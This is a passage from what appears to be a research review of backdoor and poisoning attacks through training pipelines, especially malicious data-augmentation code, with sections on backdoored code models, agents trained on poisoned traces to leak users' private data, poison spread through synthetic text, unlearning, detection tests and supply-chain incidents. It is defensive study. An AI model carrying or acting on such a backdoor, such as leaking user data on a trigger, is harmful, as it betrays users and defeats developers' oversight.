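Standardising worked only when it replaced the feature the attacker had used. Similarly, randomly rotating training pictures protected traffic-sign models only against angles within the range of rotation. An attacker can also combine two styles. For one such pair, the backdoor worked 81% of the time with both styles present and 80% with only the stronger one, so removing the weaker style would barely help.

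The last row is hard to explain. If every training example has the trigger's layout, that layout no longer distinguishes poisoned examples from clean ones, so the model should stop relying on it. Ye and colleagues themselves found that attack success fell below 50% when 60% of clean examples contained the trigger. The result shouldn't count as evidence that standardising can strengthen an attack until someone reproduces it.

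Ye and colleagues also asked ten language models to rewrite 100 poisoned examples for each attack. The models removed 48–77% of the rewrite triggers (63% on average), compared with 78–100% of the inserted ones. The study did not include retraining on the cleaned data, but removing 63% of the triggers from a dataset with 5% poison would leave nearly 2% of it poisoned, and the attack worked 70–98% of the time at 1%. Newer language models might standardise code more thoroughly. Ye and colleagues recommend fixed rules that standardise code with little computation, records of which styles are normal in a collection, and checks on who contributed each example. They tested none of these on a large scale.

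### When the source of the training traces is compromised

Companies often train agents on traces, which record what another agent saw and did at each step. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested attacks at three points in this supply chain: the saved traces, the base model that a developer downloads, and the websites or tools used by the agent being recorded. In each case the backdoor made the trained agent leak a user's private information. They ran the tests on τ-Bench, which simulates customer service with software tools, and WebArena, a set of tasks on websites.

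The attack through websites and tools is the closest parallel to malicious augmentation. The attacker controls some of what the recording agent encounters, and so gets harmful actions into the traces without touching the dataset or the training code. On τ-Bench, with 5% of the traces poisoned (200 examples), the trained agent leaked data in every triggered test. On WebArena, with 2.3% poisoned (1,242 examples), it leaked data in 91.65% of triggered tests.

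The trigger in these tests was the same planted text that had misled the recording agent, and some agents would obey such text without any poisoned training. Boisvert and colleagues therefore also tested the agents before training and found leak rates of 17% on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. Poisoned training raised these rates by 83 and 51 points. These increases are large, but an agent trained on clean traces would be a better control, because training also raised the τ-Bench agent's success at ordinary tasks from 23% to 44%, and a more capable agent might also be better at carrying out planted instructions.

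Boisvert and colleagues then ran four off-the-shelf safety models, built to detect harmful content in general rather than backdoors, on the poisoned traces. The figures are the percentages of poisoned traces caught and of clean traces wrongly flagged.

| Screening model | WebArena caught / lost | τ-Bench caught / lost |
|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard | 69.3 / 0.0 | 9.7 / 6.5 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6 / 6.0 | 20.8 / 50.3 |
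| Granite Guardian | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.4 |

AprielGuard's result on WebArena is useful, but it would leave about 380 poisoned traces. In a separate experiment that poisoned the saved traces directly, 225 was the smallest number that had any effect and 454 gave 99.1% attack success. The effect of 380 is therefore uncertain, and Boisvert and colleagues did not test it by retraining an agent on the filtered data. On τ-Bench, attack success rose from 1% with 80 poisoned traces to 97% with 100. A filter that caught just over 60% of the 200 poisoned traces might therefore stop the attack, but the best one caught 21% and flagged half the clean traces, mostly because they contained addresses and card numbers.

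### Clean training afterwards

To test a compromised base model, Boisvert and colleagues started with agents that already had the backdoor and continued training them on clean data. On τ-Bench, attack success stayed above 90% after training on up to 5,000 clean examples. On WebArena it stayed at 100%, even though the clean data came from the same source as the original traces. They also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding a backdoored τ-Bench agent for completing tasks. After three passes, its success at ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The clean tasks never contained the trigger, so nothing in the training penalised the backdoor.

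The base models were a severe test because half of the τ-Bench training data and a quarter of the WebArena data were poisoned, though augmentation code could easily poison that much data. A detector that checks for unusual changes in a model's weights caught every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and all of them on WebArena.

These results match those for rotation and shift triggers in image models, which fine-tuning barely weakened. They differ from the results for simple patches, even though the agents' trigger was also simple, just a piece of added text. Fine-tuning reliably removed the patch triggers from well-trained image models.

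### Poison in synthetic and paraphrased text

Language models often learn from text that other models wrote. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, found that ordinary poisoning rarely spreads this way. When they asked poisoned models ordinary questions, less than 0.1% of the answers contained the poison, mainly because few ordinary questions touch on the poisoned subject (at most 0.24% in the collections they examined). But they also built an attack that places the poison inside answers to ordinary questions, and it affected the next model almost as strongly as the first.

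Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, follows the same pattern. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) finds that existing backdoors do not pass reliably from the larger model to the smaller one, but that one designed to transfer does. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) compares several ways of training the smaller model, and *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) examines which backdoors distilled models acquire.

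In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) produced poisoned text that looks harmless. They told a language model to favour a particular subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and to answer 52,000 general requests briefly. They then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the subject. Models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour it, even models from a different family than the model that wrote the answers.

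The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini answered with the attacker's subject after several defences. Each figure is a percentage of 50 questions, such as requests to name a favourite. Models trained on clean text scored close to zero.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a random 10% (control) | 66 | 78 | 59 | 36 |
| Activation Clustering | 56 | 64 | 49 | 30 |
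| Spectral Signatures | 72 | 78 | 65 | 36 |
| Language model told how the attack works | 46 | 68 | 55 | 32 |
| Paraphrase of every answer | 32 | 24 | 22 | 52 |
| Classifier trained on known poison | 34 | 56 | 0 | 36 |

Paraphrasing cut the score by more than half for three of the four subjects, although the score for the UK rose. Draganov and colleagues describe the effect as marginal, which understates it. Paraphrasing helped less on the full GPT-4.1, where the scores were 44%, 60%, 8% and 44%. Paraphrasing is a partial defence, and its effect is hard to predict.

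Every example in the dataset used to test the two filters was poisoned, so the poison had no clean majority to stand out from. Flareon creates a similar problem by warping 80% of each batch of pictures. The two filters' failure fits the prediction that filters fail when most of the data is poisoned, but the subtlety of the poison could explain it equally well. A test with 5% poison would help distinguish the two explanations.

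The main attack has no trigger, so Draganov and colleagues also built a backdoored version, which made models favour Catholicism when a request mentioned Ronald Reagan. They poisoned half of its 50,000 examples. Plots show that the backdoor survived paraphrasing and screening by a language model that had been told about the attack. Direct questioning of the trained models detected the version without a trigger every time, but it also flagged a clean model 30% of the time. It worked much less well on the backdoored version.

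In those experiments, the defender controlled the paraphrasing. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can use a paraphrasing step to insert poison. An attacker who could only submit examples to the paraphraser poisoned 1% of a safety classifier's training data and made the classifier miss up to 96% of harmful requests that carried a trigger. A trusted paraphraser may remove some poison, but paraphrasing can also add it if the paraphraser processes text from strangers.

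### Can unlearning one backdoor remove another?

A defender who knows a trigger can train the model to ignore it. This was the most reliable repair in the relearning tests on image models. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this training also removes backdoors whose triggers the defender doesn't know.

Bouger and colleagues used six language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, each with up to eight backdoors. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. To remove one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text in which 1% of the examples contained that trigger followed by a normal continuation. They then tested every trigger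 on 1,000 new passages.

On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed capitalisation also removed the French one. The main exception was the fixed sentences, which still appeared almost every time after the removal of other kinds of backdoor. A control model trained on the same kind of text without triggers kept all its backdoors, so forgetting doesn't explain the results. Scores on three general tests stayed within about a point of the control on most models.

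In two of the models, the developers had planted the language backdoors during the original training, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. In the larger of the two, removing the lower-case backdoor also weakened the older language backdoors. This is the best evidence for the defence they propose, in which a defender plants a new backdoor and then removes it, hoping to remove an attacker's as well.

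To explain why some removals spread, they measured how much each component of the network changed its activity in response to a trigger. If removal i changes component ℓ by dᵢ(ℓ) on average, the distance between two removals is

D(i, j) = Σ |dᵢ(ℓ) − dⱼ(ℓ)|

For example, the distance between changes of (0.2, 0.1, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.1) is 0.1 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.5. The closer the change from removing one backdoor was to the change that would have removed another directly, the less often that other backdoor worked. The rank correlation ranged from about 0.70 to 0.95 across the six models. A defender can't use this measure to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires the trigger and a model from which that backdoor has already been removed.

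The triggers were also very similar, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge, so the models may have learned only to ignore three odd words in the middle of a passage. In one test, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. This test covered only one pair of triggers, and it doesn't show whether unlearning a patch trigger would weaken a rotation trigger. Bouger and colleagues also judged removal by whether the original triggers still worked, a check that in image models often missed backdoors that came back after a little retraining.

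*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes a related defence that adds the defender's own poison to 1% of a language model's training examples. The defence reduced attack success to near zero across several types of trigger. Like Proactive Defensive Backdoor (PDB) for images, it works only if the defender's examples reach the model unaltered.

### Which image results carry over

Clean fine-tuning left the backdoors in place in both Boisvert and colleagues' agents and Bouger and colleagues' control models, which is the clearest conflict with the image results. The cause is unclear because model size, learning rate and length of training all differ. Even so, developers of language models should not assume that ordinary further training will remove a backdoor.

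There is little evidence on how the insertion route itself affects defences. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares a backdoor planted by altering the training process with one planted through the data alone, at the same poisoning rates and with the rest of the training unchanged. Applying the same defences to both models would show how much their success depends on the route.

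| Conclusion from image models | Status for code and text | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Filters struggle more with transformation triggers than with added ones | Supported | Rewrites in the tests of Ye and colleagues |
| Altering the training examples helps only if it covers the attacker's trigger | Supported | Style standardisation by Ye and colleagues |
| A defender's own backdoor can suppress an attacker's | Supported for poison in stored data | *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* |
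| Filters fail when poison outnumbers clean data | Consistent, but subtle poison could also explain it | Draganov and colleagues |
| Clean fine-tuning usually removes a simple added trigger | Contradicted | Boisvert and colleagues, Bouger and colleagues |
| Poison from a compromised pipeline leaves nothing on disk to inspect | Contradicted where the pipeline saves its output | Boisvert and colleagues |
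| Repair data loaded through malicious code plants the backdoor again | Untested | – |
| Trigger searches on the finished model miss changes to the whole input | Untested | – |
| Certificates lapse when every model uses the same malicious code | Untested | – |

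## Checking the augmentation code and its output

Rance and colleagues advise anyone who uses an external augmentation library to check both its source code and its output. With these checks, the defender looks for the way the poison gets in and doesn't have to guess the form of the trigger. The checks can also stop an attack before the model learns the backdoor, which matters because repairs often leave part of the backdoor in place. Little direct evidence shows how well the checks work. The two studies below that measured code review used other kinds of malicious training code, and the tests on the routine's output are proposals.

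### Reading the source

A careful reader should be able to find the rotation and AugMix attacks, because the rotation code contains a line that sets the label and the AugMix code contains an optimisation loop. The Flareon attack is easier to overlook. *Flareon* prints the augmentation function before and after the attack. The original passes the pictures to RandAugment, a standard method that applies random transformations, and returns the labels unchanged. The attack version adds a few lines that warp the pictures, and the main sign of the attack is that these lines use the labels to look up the warp. A reviewer who asked why the function needs the labels would soon find the problem, but one who skimmed the code would see a plausible extra transformation.

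Many users won't read the code. Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, gave 30 final-year software students a toolkit for training a face recognition model. The toolkit secretly stored training pictures in the model's weights. Five students tried to inspect the code, and one found the malicious part, with help from a language model. Kim and colleagues also report that 93.3% of the students ran the code without changing or examining it. That would be 28 students, leaving only two who could have tried to inspect it, not five. The students knew little about deep learning, so experienced engineers might do better.

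Automated review has limits too. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* that four code scanners and 30 reviews by language models failed to identify an attack hidden in model code. However, the prompt never mentioned backdoors, and the one review they print did rate the code's handling of gradients as high risk. A more specific question, such as where the routine uses the labels, might work better.

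### Tests on the output

A defender can also run the routine and examine its output without understanding the code. The tests in the table are based on how the attacks work, and every entry is a prediction.

| Test | Rotation | Generator (DAGAN) | AugMix | Flareon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare labels before and after | Should catch it | Should miss it | Should miss it | Should miss it |
| Change the input labels and keep the seed | Should catch it, from the returned labels | Should miss it: the generator sees only the picture | Should catch it: the search uses the labels | Should catch it |
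| Replay an old batch and seed | Should miss it | Should miss it | Should catch it: the surrogate has changed | Should miss it, unless the warps are still being learned |
| Time every batch | Should miss it | Should miss it | Should catch it | Should miss it |
| Compare output with a trusted implementation | Should catch it | May catch it, with a classifier's help | Cannot say | Should catch it |
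| Retrain with the routine replaced | Should catch it | Should catch it | May catch it, from lower accuracy | Should catch it |

**Comparing labels.** Suppose the rotation routine alters a share p of the pictures in a ten-class dataset. A tenth of those already belong to class 0, so it changes a share q = 0.9p of the labels. The chance of seeing at least one change among n pictures is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

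Even with p = 1%, checking about 510 pictures gives a 99% chance of catching the attack. The comparison is fast enough for the defender to run on every batch.

CutMix is supposed to change labels, but the tester can calculate what the new label should be. If a rectangle from a truck picture covers a quarter of a cat picture, the label should be 75% cat and 25% truck. The tester could use a plain red picture for one class and a plain blue one for another, then count the pixels of each colour and compare the proportions with the label. The CutMix attack should fail this check because it labels the mixture entirely as class 0.

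**Permuting labels.** The tester runs the routine twice on the same pictures with the same random seed. For the second run, the tester shifts every label up by one, and the last class becomes the first. Most augmentation methods ignore labels, so the pictures should be identical in both runs and the returned labels should differ only by the shift. Flareon would fail this test because it would warp each picture it alters differently in the second run. The AugMix attack should also fail the test, because it uses the labels to calculate the gradients it tries to match.

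Ordinary CutMix picks the second picture at random, so its pictures should stay the same even though it mixes their labels. A method that generates or selects pictures by class would fail the test without being malicious. A failure is therefore a reason to read the code. It proves an attack only if the code has no legitimate use for the labels.

**Replaying seeds.** The tester saves a batch and its seed, runs the routine on other batches, and then repeats the first batch with the same seed. A clean routine should produce the same pictures again. The AugMix attack needs to store information between calls, as Rance and colleagues acknowledge, because it trains its surrogate alongside the victim's model. The surrogate will have changed by the replay, so the pictures should differ. Both runs have to use the same running copy of the routine, since restarting it would reset the surrogate.

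Harmless code can fail this test if it draws random numbers from a source the tester didn't seed. Checking what the routine keeps in memory helps to distinguish harmless code from malicious code. Rance and colleagues' surrogate was ResNet-50, a network with roughly 25 million weights that takes up about 100 megabytes. A routine that only flips and blends pictures doesn't need to store a network.

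**Timing batches.** The defender should time every batch separately, because an attack may use only a few batches and barely change the total running time. Training on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs takes 117,300 batches of 128. If the AugMix attack ran 200 rounds of adjustment on ten of them, and each round took as long as an ordinary update, the run would take only 1.7% longer, plus the time needed to train the surrogate. Each of those ten batches would take about 200 times as long as usual. Timing won't expose Flareon, which adds only a few arithmetic operations per pixel. *Flareon* points out that practitioners could easily use timing to catch the loss-code attack, which doubles the number of passes through the model.

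**Comparing with a trusted implementation.** If the suspect routine and the trusted one draw random numbers in the same order, the tester can compare their outputs picture by picture. Otherwise, the tester has to compare averages over many pictures. The rotation attack would produce a cluster of pictures turned by exactly 45°. Flareon's warps are smaller, but they are the same for every picture in a class, so they don't average out as random changes do. Suppose the tester passes a picture of a grid through the routine 900 times with the label "cat", and the normal random augmentation moves each point with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The average position of each point is then uncertain by 3/√900 = 0.1 pixels, so a constant displacement of half a pixel would stand out.

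This works badly for a generator, because two honestly trained generators also produce different pictures. The tester can instead run the generated pictures through a classifier trained without the generator. In the MNIST attack with p = 0.5, about half the pictures generated from 1s should look like 0s. A poor generator also makes mistakes, but they are less likely to be concentrated on one pair of digits.

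### Replacing the routine and retraining

A slower test is to train two small models on the same data with the same recipe and seed, one with the suspect routine and the other with a trusted replacement, to provide an unpoisoned model for comparison. The tester has to set off the backdoor as well as compare clean accuracy, because a backdoor may barely change clean accuracy.

The tester can get the trigger from the suspect routine itself, by passing it pictures that neither model has trained on. Both models then classify the results. If the routine is Flareon and the tester gives it cats labelled as trucks, it will put the truck warp on about 80% of them. The model trained with the routine should classify most of the warped cats as trucks, while its twin should still classify most of them as cats. The same test should reveal the rotation and generator attacks, since both routines add the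 trigger to some of the pictures they return.

The AugMix attack should go undetected in this comparison because its pictures don't contain the trigger. It did lower clean accuracy, which the tester might notice. The attack might also fail to backdoor a small model whose architecture differs from the surrogate's. For all four attacks, the tester should repeat the training with several seeds, because even two models trained without an attack will classify some pictures differently.

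A team with a trusted replacement could use it and skip the test. The test makes more sense when the suspect routine does something the replacement can't, or when the team has already trained a large model with the suspect routine and wants to know whether to throw the model away.

### When the routine behaves well during the test

All these tests assume that the routine behaves the same way in a test as in real training. Malicious code might act only after thousands of batches, or only on a machine set up for training. Real malware already checks the machine it runs on. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) analyses malicious code that identified the operating system and processor before choosing what to download.

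The defender should therefore test during the real run. They can compare labels and record times for every batch, and save some batches with their seeds to examine later. Saving 1% of batches would soon catch a routine that acts in every epoch, but if only ten batches were malicious, the sample would have about a 10% chance of including any of them. CIFAR-10 is small enough that the defender can save every batch.

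A better defence is to keep the labels away from the routine. Trusted code would send it only the pictures, then attach the original labels to the pictures it returns. The rotation attack could no longer change a label, Flareon couldn't look up the right warp, and the AugMix attack couldn't calculate its gradients. CutMix would need trusted code to mix the labels. The routine would also have to run in a separate, restricted process, because a malicious Python package can read and change almost anything else in the same program. This is also a proposal, and it has two gaps. A routine could include its own classifier to guess the labels, though that would make it larger and slower. The generator attack doesn't need the labels, so it would still work.

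### Have attackers done this to real packages?

Attackers have repeatedly compromised software that machine learning teams install. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. Test versions of PyTorch, the training framework, depended on a package of the same name, and the installer chose the public copy over PyTorch's own. PyTorch's *Compromised nightly dependency* reports that the malicious package collected environment variables, login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. The attack did not affect PyTorch's stable releases.

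In December 2024, attackers added malicious code to four releases of Ultralytics, a popular object-detection library. Three of the releases installed a cryptocurrency miner, and the fourth collected environment variables. Schulz and colleagues investigated whether the attack had involved a backdoored model and found no sign of a malicious model file. This finding does not establish whether the library had tampered with models during training.

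The closest case to an augmentation attack came in April 2026, when attackers compromised two versions of PyTorch Lightning, a framework that runs the training loop. The developers' advisory, published in entry *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) of the OSV vulnerability database, describes code that appeared to harvest credentials. At the advisory's last update on May 12, the developers were still investigating the cause of the compromise and the full behaviour of the code. They told users to replace their credentials and rebuild affected systems, but gave no advice about models trained with those versions.

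Other attacks hit software that runs language models or agents rather than training them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a March attack on LiteLLM, which passes requests to language models. Users downloaded the credential-stealing versions more than 119,000 times in about two and a half hours. Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version stole credentials and loaded more code from a remote server. In November, attackers used Microsoft's Agent Framework package to spread login-stealing malware (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*).

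None of the reports on the three training packages describes a backdoor planted in a model. This is only weak evidence that nobody has planted one, because a backdoor would be much harder to notice than what these attackers did. Some Ultralytics users noticed a problem when Google's Colab service banned them for suspected abuse. Augmentation code that slightly warps pictures would not trigger such a ban. But attackers can make money immediately from stolen credentials and cryptocurrency, so most may have little reason to plant a backdoor. The incidents show that outsiders can get code into training software, which is the access an augmentation attack needs.

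### Pinned versions and signed releases

The usual protection against a compromised package is a lock file, which records the exact version of each package and a cryptographic hash of its contents. The installer then accepts only packages that match. PyPI estimated that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs had no fixed version and fetched the latest release. A lock file guarantees that the code hasn't changed since the team chose it, so it protects the team only if that version contained no malicious code.

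PyPI also recommends waiting a few days before installing a new release. A three-day wait would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM versions released in March, which PyPI quarantined within three hours. It might not have been enough for torchtriton, which affected installs over five days. Waiting helps only if someone else discovers the problem in the meantime, and a subtle change to augmentation code could go unnoticed for months.

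A signed attestation records which build process published a release. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes an attack on Ultralytics in which attestations helped identify only two of the four malicious releases. The attacker got the first two published through the project's own build process, so their attestations looked normal. The other two had no attestations because the attacker published them with an old access token.

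In May 2026, attackers stole a signing token from the memory of a build machine and used it to publish malicious JavaScript packages with valid signed attestations. The build platform didn't meet the isolation requirement for the security level it claimed, according to *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) by SLSA, the project that sets the standard for such attestations. Requiring a second approval before release may not help either. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers in the October attack on LiteLLM used stolen GitHub tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them.

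Signatures and lock files offer no protection when the library's own author is the attacker, because the malicious release is the official one. The generator attack is the hardest case because a generator needs a file of weights, which reviewers can't read. PyPI advises projects not to accept such binary or otherwise opaque files from contributors. A team that needs a generator could train it from scratch on its own data, using code it has reviewed.

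## Testing a defence against attacks it has not seen

A team that can't fully review its augmentation code has to rely on a defence that may face a kind of attack its designers never tested. Ordinary test scores are a poor guide to how the defence will perform against such an attack, because the designers choose the test attacks and can adjust the defence until it passes. Most of the evaluations that Abad and colleagues reviewed use simple, visible patches, so a defence can pass many tests without being tested against a transformation trigger.

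Researchers have tried to get better estimates of how a defence handles unseen attacks by keeping whole families of attacks out of development, running contests with hidden attacks, letting an attacker study the finished defence, and measuring how easily a model learns any backdoor.

### Holding out a whole family

Testing a defence against unseen attacks requires holding out a whole family, meaning every attack of one kind, such as all transformation triggers. If the testers hold out only individual attacks, a good score can come from a near copy of an attack the designers used for tuning. For example, a green patch in the final test is very similar to the red and yellow corner patches on which a detector may have been tuned.

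The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, which the organisers released or tested in rounds. To check whether detectors had become too specialised, the evaluators ran each detector built for one of three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from the other two.

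Only running earlier detectors on later models tests them against unknown attacks, since teams in later rounds had already seen the earlier models. The results of these tests were poor. Two teams had August detectors that did well on August models, but these detectors kept only a little of that performance on December models. None of the stronger team's December detectors did well on February models. Reese and colleagues present the results as heat maps, without figures for the size of the drop. The rounds also differed in more than their triggers.

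*The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) reports figures from a smaller test. Entrants reconstructed triggers from a backdoored image classifier, and people then tried to recognise the reconstructions. TrojAI's evaluators entered FEUD, which they had designed mainly for patches. When 100 participants chose among eight options, an average of 59% recognised FEUD's reconstructions of four patch triggers, and 63% recognised those of four everyday objects, such as a fork and a doughnut. For four "style" triggers, which give the whole picture a texture such as jaguar fur or wood grain, the average was 12.5%, the same as guessing. Four triggers of each kind is a small sample, but the failure on whole-picture triggers is consistent with the results for saved rotations.

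Backdoors can also be unfamiliar because they are weak. In a TrojAI round on language models, the four best detectors separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly, but the official test included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tested them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. Weaker backdoors made much less difference in an earlier round on question answering, where the median fall in ROC-AUC (the chance that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one) was under 0.05. An augmentation attacker can weaken a backdoor by lowering the probability of altering each picture, so a test should include several probabilities.

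### Contests with hidden attacks

TrojAI's organisers also kept most of their test models secret. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which the organisers ran without an internet connection, so teams could not inspect the hidden models by hand. But teams could gradually tune a detector to the hidden set by resubmitting roughly every 12 hours, so the organisers kept a further set of models in reserve.

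In the February 2021 round, detectors often did better on the released models than on the hidden ones. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the released models and poorly on both hidden sets. Detectors did about equally well on the two hidden sets, so the teams had apparently not learned much from repeated submissions. These results are evidence about overfitting, but the hidden models were only new examples of familiar attacks, because the organisers had split a single collection of models into the three sets.

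The same limit applies to a 2025 contest run with the European Space Agency and described in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026). The organisers hid a different trigger in each of 45 models that forecast spacecraft data. Fifteen triggers counted towards a public leaderboard and the other 30 decided the result. Entrants knew how long each trigger was and that the model would repeat it in its forecast. The winner's reconstructions were off by 4.4% of the trigger's range on average, compared with 17.3% for an entry of all zeros.

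The winning program began with 35 simple shapes because its designers assumed that a person had created the triggers and would have chosen conspicuous patterns. They based the shapes' approximate size on an example in the contest's documentation. This was sensible in a contest, but a real attacker would not supply an example and could choose a less regular pattern.

Entrants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge had to recover 1,000 triggers from one language model. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that three standard methods scored only 0.105–0.131 out of 1 on recall, a measure of how much of the planted triggers they recovered. But entrants could fairly easily find other text that produced the attacker's outputs. Finding an input that works is therefore much easier than finding the one the attacker planted, as the searches on repaired image models also suggested.

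The most recent contest, the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), allows a more direct comparison. Entrants had to suppress backdoors in language models without the training data, a clean copy of the model or any information about the triggers. They practised on one set of models for almost three months, then had a week to work on a second set. The score, out of 100, combines usefulness on ordinary inputs with resistance to the backdoor. The clean reference is a model trained without a backdoor, and the baseline averages the weights of several backdoored models.

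| Task | Clean reference, practice → test | Winner, practice → test | Baseline, practice → test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 90.51 → 87.45 | 93.10 → 90.98 | 87.38 → 81.15 |
| Classification 1 | 90.39 → 88.15 | 94.50 → 95.49 | 89.86 → 75.73 |
| Classification 2 | 95.66 → 91.86 | 97.49 → 95.83 | 88.26 → 75.20 |
| Multilingual 2 | 91.32 → 71.14 | 92.49 → 76.21 | 89.64 → 62.44 |

The winner's overall score fell by about two points, but the clean reference's score fell by three. Most of the reference's drop came from the second multilingual task, which was evidently harder in the test phase even for a model with no backdoor. Without the clean reference, an observer might have attributed the winner's drop to the new attacks.

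The baseline is more informative because it is a simple, fixed method. On the two classification tasks, it lost 12 and 9 points more than the clean reference. The winner lost no more than the clean reference, but that team could adapt its method during the test week, with up to five submissions per track. The results don't identify the backdoors, so it is unclear whether the second set contained new kinds of attack or only new examples.

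All these contests start with a finished model, so they can't test a filter on stored files or a check on augmentation code. They also include few triggers that resemble a rotation. The closest were colour filters applied to the whole picture, which TrojAI's organisers called "Instagram triggers" and used to challenge methods that search for a compact patch.

### Letting the attacker go second

An attack hidden from the defender may not be designed to beat the defence, whereas an adaptive attacker studies the defence first. In one track of the *Trojan Detection Challenge* (CodaLab, 2022), entrants submitted backdoored networks, the organisers ran several detectors on them, and the networks that were hardest to detect won.

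In *Game of Trojans* (2022), an attacker who had trained against the detector evaded it every time. Adaptive loss code also evaded Neural Cleanse every time.

Augmentation code usually can't calculate how the victim's weights affect a defence, but its author can test triggers in advance. They can train their own small models, varying the trigger's angle, blur or warp, then apply the defence to each model and keep the trigger that survives best. This takes computing time but no access to the victim. A fair evaluation should therefore give the attacker the defence's code and settings. It should also state how many attempts they had, because a trigger that beats the defence on the third attempt is a more serious problem than one found on the three-hundredth. If every attempt fails, the result still applies only to that attacker and that number of attempts.

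### Mithridates and the resistance point

In all the tests so far, someone has to choose the attacks. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built Mithridates for engineers who don't know which attack to expect. It measures how much poisoned data a training setup can take before the model learns an especially easy backdoor.

The easy backdoor is a random pattern covering 5% of each input. On a CIFAR-10 picture, that is about 154 of the 3,072 pixel values. If P is the pattern and M is a mask that is 0 where the pattern goes and 1 elsewhere, the poisoned picture is

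x* = M·x + (1 − M)·P

and its label becomes a fixed class. The tool poisons different shares of the training set, trains a model on each version and plots how often the pattern works. With very little poison it hardly ever works, and with enough it nearly always does. The resistance point is where the steep rise begins to level off. In practice, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use the share at which success is halfway between its lowest and highest values.

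They argue that any realistic backdoor needs at least as much poison as this one. A smaller or subtler trigger is harder to learn, and a larger one would be pointless because adversarial patches covering 2–10% of an image can already fool an unpoisoned model.

Mithridates then looks for training settings that raise the resistance point:

1. It searches for ordinary settings that give good clean accuracy, such as a learning rate and batch size.
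2. It measures the resistance point with those settings.
3. It poisons the training set at twice that level and searches again, this time for settings that keep clean accuracy high and the backdoor's success low.
4. It measures the resistance point again with the new settings.

The third step can produce a range of compromises for the engineer to choose from, or it can maximise a single score:

α × (clean accuracy) − (1 − α) × (backdoor success)

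An engineer willing to lose three points of clean accuracy to cut backdoor success by 100 points would set α to 100/103, or about 0.97. The settings include common ways to stop a model from memorising rare examples, such as limiting the size of each update or randomly changing some labels. The first search trained 99 models and the second trained 360.

On CIFAR-10, the resistance point rose from 0.006% of the training set (3 pictures) to 0.032% (16 pictures), and clean accuracy fell from 89.3% to 86.5%. The resistance point rose 2.5-fold on ImageNet and 3.4- to 3.9-fold on three other datasets, with accuracy losses of 1.3 to 3.3 points. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then tested the new CIFAR-10 settings on more realistic backdoors, which the search had not used. The table shows about how many pictures the attacker had to poison.

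| Backdoor | Ordinary settings | Mithridates settings | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large random pattern (used in the search) | 3 | 16 | 5.3× |
| Clean-label attack (Narcissus) | 9 | 33 | 3.7× |
| One trigger with two target classes | 27 | 72 | 2.7× |
| Single pixel | 97 | 294 | 3.0× |
| Pattern that changes size and position | 128 | 388 | 3.0× |

This is one of the few direct comparisons between a known attack and attacks kept out of tuning. The benefit shrank from about fivefold for the known attack to about threefold for the others. These figures compare gains, however, and every realistic attack still needed more pictures than the easy one.

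Raising the resistance point ninefold lowered clean accuracy by 15 points, and raising it about a hundredfold lowered accuracy by 42 points. Settings that stop a model from learning rare poisoned examples can also stop it from learning rare genuine ones. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat pictures, the more resistant settings lowered accuracy on cats.

None of this helps much against malicious augmentation code, which is outside the scope of Mithridates. A routine that alters 1% of pictures poisons about 500 per epoch, 31 times the improved resistance point for the easy backdoor. Even the hundredfold setting, which lowers clean accuracy to 46.9%, tolerates only about 312 poisoned pictures. The measure doesn't apply to the AugMix attack, because none of its training pictures contains the trigger.

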